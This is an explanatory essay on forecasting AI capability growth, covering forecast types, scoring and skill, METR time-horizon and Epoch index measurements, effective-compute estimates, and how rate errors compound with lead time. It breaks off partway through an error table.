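# How far ahead forecasts of AI capability growth can usefully reach

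## What a forecast of AI growth claims, and how to tell whether it is informative

A forecast of AI growth is a prediction of how capable artificial intelligence will be at some future time, or how much computing power it will use. Governments, investors and AI companies use such forecasts to decide when to write rules, where to invest and whom to train. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, and some run online platforms where volunteers post and revise estimates. Others extend a measured trend, or model how growth in computing power makes AI more capable.

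Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did most of the drafting, and people did the checking. The review found that surveys, platforms and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system about as able as a person across most intellectual work. It also found that the field has no body of AGI forecasts whose dates have passed, so nobody can yet say how well the methods work.

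A forecast's lead time is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in October 2026 about the end of 2030 has a lead time of a little over four years. Most people expect forecasts to get worse as lead time grows. How fast they get worse, and at what lead time they stop being useful, depend on what the forecaster claims.

### Levels, dates and probabilities

Forecasters make three kinds of claim: a level at a date, the date of a milestone, and the probability of an event by a date.

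A level is a quantity, such as the computing power that AI developers will have at the end of 2030. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, considers a thousandfold rise in one such quantity by the end of the decade. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks its users for the date of a milestone. They forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives probabilities by date for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

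A forecaster can convert one kind of claim into another, but only by adding an assumption. Suppose that computing power grows tenfold a year and that some milestone needs a thousand times today's amount. The milestone is then three years away, and a spread of possible growth rates gives a spread of possible dates, from which one can read the probability for any year. But the thousandfold figure assumes that we know how computing power translates into ability. Genewein and colleagues regard that step as the hard part and the growth of computing power as easier to forecast. A forecaster may therefore predict the level of computing power rather well and still have little idea when the milestone will arrive.

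The wording of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about timing in two ways. In "fixed-years" questions, it gives a year and asks for the probability that AI will have reached a milestone by then. In "fixed-probabilities" questions, it gives a probability and asks for the year. A perfectly consistent respondent's answers to both would lie on the same curve, but people are less consistent than that. Sarma and colleagues note that changes of framing can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

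Much of this work concerns transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can observe such a change directly on a given day, so forecasters usually substitute something narrower, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of mental work. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often confuse: a system with the capability exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and its effects show up in productivity or the labour market. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

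### Exponential growth and effective compute

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is therefore constant. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every D years, it reaches x₀ × 2^(t/D) after t years. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, and one that grows tenfold a year doubles about every three and a half months.

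Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, which need less computing for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. The rounding matters over a decade, because tenfold yearly growth compounds to a factor of 10 billion and 11.25-fold growth to about 32 billion.

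Effective compute is an input, and it does not determine how capable AI systems become. If each step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capability. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues allow for either case, or anything in between.

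Genewein and colleagues also allow for faster growth. If AI systems speed up AI research, the growth rate may itself rise as the systems improve, and growth can become hyperbolic. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, and the next three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then fits within twenty-four months, and on paper the quantity becomes infinite at that point. Real systems run into friction long before then, and the curve bends into an S. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the friction sets in for AI research.

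### Why a median may not help

This is where the same report raises its doubt about forecasting. When uncertainty meets exponential or hyperbolic growth, Genewein and colleagues write, the margins widen very quickly, and "the mean or median prediction may not be very informative for decision-making". (The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of.)

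Their own figures are an example of this. They estimate that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but cite another published estimate of sixfold. With the sixfold estimate, effective compute grows by a factor of 22.5 a year instead of 11.25. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year, eight after three years, and about a thousand after ten.

How much this disagreement matters, though, depends on what is being forecast. A milestone that needs 10 billion times today's effective compute would arrive in about nine and a half years at the slower growth rate and about seven and a half at the faster one. Forecasts that differ a thousandfold on how much effective compute there will be on a given date can therefore differ by only two years on when the milestone arrives. The thousandfold difference is a problem for someone who needs to know how much electricity to supply in 2036,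 but the two-year difference is not a problem for someone who only needs to know whether the milestone falls in the next decade. This holds only if both forecasters agree on what the milestone requires and growth stays exponential.

Genewein and colleagues have another reason for doubt. Some forces speed up research, while others, such as the rising effort each new discovery takes, slow it down. The long-run outcome depends on the difference between these two rates, which is hard to measure early on. They think it equally possible that the current approach to AI will reach its limits by the end of the decade. They still recommend forecasting, using several different models, tracking the main indicators closely, and revising often. But in this passage they don't estimate how many years ahead a forecast becomes "not very informative", and nobody can until that phrase is defined.

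A forecast is informative if it beats a simple reference forecast, its interval (the range of outcomes given as likely) is narrow enough for the decision at hand, and its answer still holds under another defensible model.

### Beating a reference forecast

A reference forecast is the one a person would make without the method being tested, such as a base rate or equal probabilities for all possible outcomes. Weather forecasters have long compared their forecasts with climatology, the long-run average for the time of year, and persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. A weather model that cannot beat these reference forecasts has added nothing.

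To tell whether a forecast beats a reference forecast, we have to score both. The usual score for probabilities of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the difference between them, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

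A calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Each one scores 0.2², or 0.04, when it comes true and 0.8², or 0.64, when it doesn't, so the average score is 0.16, which equals 0.80 × 0.20. Skill is the share of the reference's score that the forecast removes, in this case 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%. If the same forecaster can justify only a 60% forecast, the expected score is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the skill falls to 4%. Lowering the forecast from 80% to 60% moves it two thirds of the way to a coin toss but removes nearly nine tenths of the skill.

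| Calibrated forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill against a 50% reference | Settled questions needed to see the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 64% | about 10 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 36% | about 30 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 16% | about 85 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 4% | about 385 |

The last column shows roughly how many independent questions must resolve before the average advantage over the coin toss is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A skill of 4% requires hundreds. Questions about AI many years ahead do not resolve in such numbers. Sempere observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that they also take many years to resolve, so a forecaster gets few rounds of predicting, checking and improving.

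All of this assumes that the forecaster is calibrated. If a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than the coin toss. A forecaster who is as confident at long lead times as at short ones can easily score this badly.

The reference forecast needs to be chosen as carefully as the score. Sempere describes a world in which a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every year without one, a forecaster who says 0% scores slightly better than one who says 2%, and this may go on for decades. If the catastrophe happens once in fifty years, the average Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.0200 for the forecaster who said 0% and 0.0196 for the one who correctly said 2%. A forecast of "no change" can therefore look excellent until the catastrophe happens, and even then its Brier score is barely worse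 than that of the correct forecast, which makes the Brier score a poor measure for rare events.

"No change" is too easy a baseline for forecasts of the level of AI capability. Effective compute has grown for a decade, so almost any forecast of growth will beat "no change", and doing so is little evidence that the forecast is informative. A complicated model of AI progress should be compared with a harder baseline, such as a straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend.

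### Width, and a second model

A forecaster can stay calibrated at any lead time by making the interval wide enough. A forecast of "some time between next year and 2100" may well be correct but will help almost nobody. How narrow the interval must be depends on the user. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far ahead ecosystems can be forecast, gives the example of a weather forecast with a margin of 2°C. This is good enough for the general public but may be useless to a farmer whose crop dies at a particular temperature.

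The same is true of the Astral Codex Ten forecast for AI, whose middle half spans eighteen years, from 2027 to 2045. That range is little help to a university deciding whether to open a new five-year degree now or in 2032. But an agency that would start emergency planning at any chance above 10% can act on the forecast, because it implies a 25% chance by 2027, and the upper end makes no difference to that decision. So we can't tell whether the interval is useful without knowing what someone would do differently at each end of it. Sempere complains that AI forecasts are seldom tied to a particular choice, and that questions such as how many papers researchers will post by 2030 are easy to score but hard to act on.

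The interval also usually comes from a single model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. The last test is therefore how much the forecast changes when the model changes. Sarma and colleagues trace the history of researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match some benchmark, typically an estimate of the brain's. In 2020 it gave a median of around 2050. Later analysts fed newer trend data into models of this type, with much the same structure, and got central estimates around 2030. If new inputs can move the answer by about two decades, a change of structure, say from exponential to hyperbolic growth, can move it at least as far.

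The test counts only defensible rival models, because someone can always invent a model that gives a different answer, and no forecast would pass if every such model counted. A defensible rival should fit the past record about as well, and its extra assumptions should have some evidence behind them. A forecast can also pass when it shouldn't, which is harder to spot. Several models may agree because they all rely on the same data and the same assumption that investment continues. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods on earlier dates as a real signal, but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

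### Useful lead time

A forecast's useful lead time is the longest lead time at which it still beats a reference forecast by enough to matter for the decision at hand.

Other fields use similar measures. Wesselkamp and colleagues define a "forecast limit" as the moment when the error exceeds that of a reference model or a tolerance the user has stated. Computing it requires observations to check against, a scoring function and the tolerance. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a paper on air pollution, uses the longest lead time, up to seven steps ahead, at which a model has any positive skill over persistence. Slight positive skill is weak support for a high-stakes decision, which is why the definition above says "by enough to matter".

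How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how much skill the planner needs. For example, suppose a forecaster of yes-or-no questions about AI stays calibrated and can justify 90% confidence one year ahead, 80% at three years, 70% at five and 60% at eight. A planner who needs skill above 10% can use the forecasts at five years but not at eight. A planner who needs 30%, perhaps because a wrong move would be hard to undo, can use the same forecasts at three years but not at five.

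A forecast can stop being useful because the method is poor, or because too little about the future can be inferred from the available information. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, distinguishes the two cases using a different score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With that score, the largest possible gain over a baseline that ignores current information equals the mutual information between that information and the future, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If this quantity is smaller than the gain a user needs, no method can achieve that gain without new information.

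The mathematics behind this is standard, as Catt says, but it is hard to apply to AI. Although the ceiling is a useful idea for AI, nobody can yet calculate it with confidence. To describe the ceiling as a function of lead time alone, Catt has to assume that the statistical behaviour of the series does not change over time. AI growth may well break that assumption, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development. His baseline also requires a long-run distribution of outcomes, and there is no such record for an event that has never happened.

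### Milestones that nobody can score

A forecast can be scored only against an outcome, and for many AI milestones people cannot agree on what the outcome would be. The most recent AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), shows how much the definition can matter. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues about two milestones that both sound like AGI. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

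According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the respondents put the 50% date for every task at 2042 and for every occupation at 2098.

The date for all occupations is 56 years later than the date for all tasks, but it should be the same or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. The survey paper gives no clear explanation for the gap, though it suggests that the definitions and the wording of the questions contribute. The 2023 survey also had a gap, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Part of the gap must therefore come from how people respond to a question, and a sharper definition alone would not remove it. The sample is also limited, since only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and it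 probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies.

Two honest judges could score the forecast "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" in opposite ways. Using the technical term, "high-level machine intelligence", does not fully remove the ambiguity. Sarma and colleagues define it in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task. In their chapter on definitions, they use the same term for systems that do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey and sets a much lower bar.

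A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be checked only if experts can agree on whether it has arrived, and a small poll suggests that they don't agree even when given the same definition. In October 2026 the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years.

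The consultancy Forrester handled the problem of defining AGI better than most. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that AGI had arrived by criteria its analysts had written down in August 2025, before the argument over the newest models began. The criteria may be too easy, but readers can check them. Sempere, whose colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI", describes another approach: ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and some ideas stay vague however many questions one asks. Many forecasters prefer to forecast something already measured, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete, and leave the definition of AGI to others.

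## Measuring how fast AI capability is growing

Many forecasters start from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, because anyone can time a person doing a task. Most of their figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system takes.

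### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR estimates the growth rate of AI capability from a set of 170 tasks. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to 30 hours. In one of the easiest, a person picks the shell script out of four file names in about three seconds. In one of the hardest, a programmer spends eight hours trying to make a tool for testing stock trades run thirty times faster.

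Skilled professionals then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Next, each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

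p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. If h is one hour and β is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the model succeeds on about 35% of two-hour tasks and reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

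A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

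The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. The line through all twelve frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

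### Why the doubling time is surer than the time horizon

The uncertainty interval around a single model's time horizon is far wider than the one around the doubling time, even though the doubling time is calculated from the horizons. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic plot, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

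The choice of whom to time has the same effect. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model's horizon could be ten minutes or well over an hour depending on whose times are used, but the doubling time would be the same if the ratio between the two groups' times stayed constant.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write nearly all the code, supports the same conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would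 shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the newest models would look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The error would matter more over short periods. Missing one doubling would hardly change a count of twelve over six years, but it would be a quarter of the doublings in a year that should have had four.

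The long tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, with 31 that take eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people take on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The upper bound on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that release, was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks.

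### Which years, and which tasks

The same January release contained three doubling times, which differ only in the year the line starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The yearly growth in the bottom row is nearly five times that in the top row. This difference is much larger than the confidence interval of roughly ±19% that Kwa and colleagues gave, because their interval covers random variation in tasks and attempts but not the choice of period. The line from 2019 also combines old and new measurements, since METR did not test the pre-2023 models on the new tasks.

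There is a reasonable case for measuring growth from the recent years. Around 2024, AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts. If that changed the pace of growth, the data from before 2024 reflect a process that has ended. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain.

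The case for the longer period is that a trend fitted to only a few models can have almost any slope. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, points out that the first hint of a speed-up rested on six data points. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. A forecaster who uses the 89-day figure for 2030 is assuming that whatever caused the speed-up will last, and should say so.

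The line on a plot nearly always looks steeper from some year onward, so choosing the starting year after seeing the plot can exaggerate the change.

The estimated doubling time depends about as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of years. Since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. On their own tasks, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, but they got about 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They suspect the difference comes from the estimates of how long humans take. The SWE-bench estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code, so they may understate how long an outsider needs, especially on the easier problems. Early models, which could solve only the easy problems, would then get time horizons that are too short, which would make the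 growth trend too steep.

At the other extreme, *Think Fast* (2026) measured models that had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Their time horizons doubled about once a year, with doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days across subjects. Growth was still exponential, but much slower. Part of the difference presumably comes from the reasoning that models now do before they answer, which this test excludes.

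### The correction and the ceiling

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that keeps estimates from becoming too extreme. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from the same month, reports an effect of up to 20% on recent models. The doubling times in the table above predate the correction, which would probably not change them much. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain 8.2 doublings. Reducing the last time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days.

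A harder problem is that METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that it often fails. If the model completes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate of where it lies depends on a few results. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

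METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

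Newsroom America also says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues reported seven months, and only the data from later years support a figure near four months. Anyone who takes a doubling time from a news report should check which years it covers.

Longer tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Timing ten people on a single month-long task, for example, would take ten person-months. As the tasks get longer, METR will probably have to estimate more of the human completion times, which the whole measure depends on.

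### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. It does not require data on how long tasks take humans. A single benchmark covers only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. As a result, the oldest and newest models may never have been tested on the same benchmark.

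A technique called "benchmark stitching" gets round this. Each model has an unknown ability, C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, D, and an unknown value, a, for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is σ(a × (C − D)), the same logistic curve as before. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

This method can compare models that share no test. For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model 50% on a hard one, where both benchmarks have a = 1. Each model's ability then equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. A third model took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, so its ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four units harder than the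 easy one, and the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

Genewein and colleagues consider stitching benchmarks together a sound basis for extrapolating capability, but the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else therefore gets a middling score. Where few models have been tested on both of the benchmarks being linked, an error in those models' scores shifts every estimate beyond that link. The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary, so a rise from 75 to 150 would not mean that a model had become twice as capable.

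Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index sped up once and then rose steadily, with no sign by September 2026 of the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons*. According to a METR estimate quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

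Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This almost exactly matches METR's figure for models since 2023 and is much slower than the 89-day pace. The match deserves limited weight because the five-point rule comes from some of the same models and is approximate. Four points per doubling would give 104 days, and six would give 157.

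### Effective compute and the uncertain third factor

Genewein and colleagues put yearly growth in effective compute at 11.25-fold, the product of growth in hardware (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithms (3). Some of these factors are more reliable than others.

The hardware factor comes from six decades of records of computing power per dollar, and Genewein and colleagues think it is probably the least uncertain. The spending factor is based on only about ten years of data. The product of the two, 3.75, can be checked against the computing power used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

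To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and ask how much computing later methods need to reach it. A standard example is AlexNet, a neural network that set a record for recognising images in 2012. Genewein and colleagues write that the computing needed to match it has fallen at about twice the rate of Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), "that is 3x per year". This wording is loose, because doubling Moore's law's yearly factor of 1.5 gives 3, but doubling the growth rate means applying the factor twice, which gives 2.25. Using 2.25 would make the overall product about 8.4. Genewein and colleagues also cite studies of language models that found similar or perhaps higher rates over a shorter period.

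Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold a year, which comes from benchmark stitching and has a range of 1 to 50. The highest estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold. The table shows what each estimate would imply if hardware and spending together grow 3.75-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
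|---|---|---|
| 1x (none) | 3.75x | 6.3 months |
| 3x | 11.25x | 3.4 months |
| 6x | 22.5x | 2.7 months |
| 16x | 60x | 2.0 months |
| 50x | 188x | 1.6 months |
| 60x | 225x | 1.5 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Matching an old result with less computing power is easier than getting a new best result with the same computing power. Someone trying to match last year's best model knows that it can be done and roughly how, and may be able to train on that model's output. The computing power needed to catch up can therefore fall very fast while the frontier advances more slowly. To forecast when AI will first do something, a forecaster needs the rate of progress at the frontier, and the catch-up rate is probably too high.

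Another difficulty is that AI companies have increased computing power and improved their algorithms at the same time. Many ways of dividing a new model's improvement between the two fit the data almost equally well, which helps explain how an estimated range for algorithmic progress can run from none to fiftyfold. The gain from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the model. If a new method saves half the computing in a small model and nine tenths in a large one, no single yearly factor describes the progress.

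The price of a given level of AI capability reflects several causes, so it is harder to use as a measure of progress than it looks. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price customers pay for a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, or thirteenfold in another analysis. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies account for part of this fall. A forecaster who multiplied the price trend by the hardware trend would count the hardware improvements twice.

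### A straight line on one scale is a curve on another

Whether growth is constant depends on the unit used to measure it. If a model's time horizon quadruples at each step, from 1 hour to 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 hours, its growth is a straight line on the time-horizon plot. But with the same logistic curve as in the earlier example, its scores on a benchmark of 40-hour tasks are about 4%, 12%, 31%, 60%, 83% and 94%. Someone who saw only the first four scores would conclude that progress was accelerating, while the last three alone would suggest it was slowing down.

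Real measures disagree in this way too. OpenAI has proposed tracking log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that this measure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then showed a huge leap to GPT-6.2. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours over the years in which log-perplexity barely moved, probably because log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

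Even the time a task takes humans may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

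In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a time horizon of an hour. So in 2023 and 2024 the best models crossed the range where time horizons are easy to lengthen, and some of the faster doubling since 2023 may come from how the horizon is measured. That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 113 days, or about every 130 days if the March correction lowered only the later model's horizon, by the full 20%. Two models are weak evidence, but both are beyond the easy range.

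Lewis (2026) takes the objection furthest in *General capability*. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or stalling, we need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but the relation may be badly distorted. If a benchmark can only rank models, we can stretch or squeeze parts of its scale without contradicting any result, so questions such as whether progress is speeding up have no answer.

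The logic seems sound, but it applies to one scale at a time. If several measures that work differently change pace at about the same time, they are unlikely to all be distorted at the same point. There is some evidence of this kind. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on tidy and messier tasks, although the models did worse on the messier ones. In follow-up work on other subjects, METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three separate measures.

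However, the measures are not fully independent. As Epoch AI notes, its three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good for work that a computer can check and weak for everything else. It also shows when the pace changed more clearly than by how much.

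A forecaster can avoid part of Lewis's objection by predicting the measured quantity itself. To predict when the 50% time horizon will pass one month, we need only its past values in hours, whether or not each doubling represents an equal gain in "true" capability. The objection still applies to predictions of what AI could do with a one-month time horizon. Naam estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI are about 16 minutes long, far shorter than the benchmarks would suggest. To forecast a real-world milestone, we need to estimate the gap between benchmark and real-world performance as well as the growth rate, and that gap may change from year to year.

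## Carrying the error in the growth rate forward

When a forecaster extends a growth trend, the estimated growth rate may be wrong, and later events may push progress off the trend. Both errors grow with lead time, but at different speeds.

Forecast errors are easier to follow on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, an error of 0.7 means the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about two.

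### Shocks and rate errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the size of both errors from a simple model of how technologies get cheaper. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock might be a shortage of materials or a discovery that comes a year early. Its effect is permanent, so a technology that gets ahead of its trend by luck continues from there. The model has no feedback in which progress speeds up further progress.

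Shocks in different years partly cancel out. If they are independent, their variances add, so the total variance after τ years is K²τ. The typical error is the square root of that, K√τ, so it is only twice as large at four years as at one.

An error in the growth rate never cancels out. The forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the past m years. Those years had shocks too, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast then repeats the same mistake every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large. Adding the two parts gives

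variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the lead time τ equals the record length m. Future shocks cause most of the error at shorter lead times, and error in the estimated growth rate causes most of it at longer ones, where the total error grows almost in proportion to the lead time.

METR's record of time horizons covered about seven years by January 2026, but its fastest trend, a doubling every 89 days, was based on only two years of data. The table compares records of these two lengths and gives the typical error in units of K.

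| Lead time | Typical error, 7-year record | Share of variance from the rate | Typical error, 2-year record | Share of variance from the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 K | 13% | 1.2 K | 33% |
| 2 years | 1.6 K | 22% | 2.0 K | 50% |
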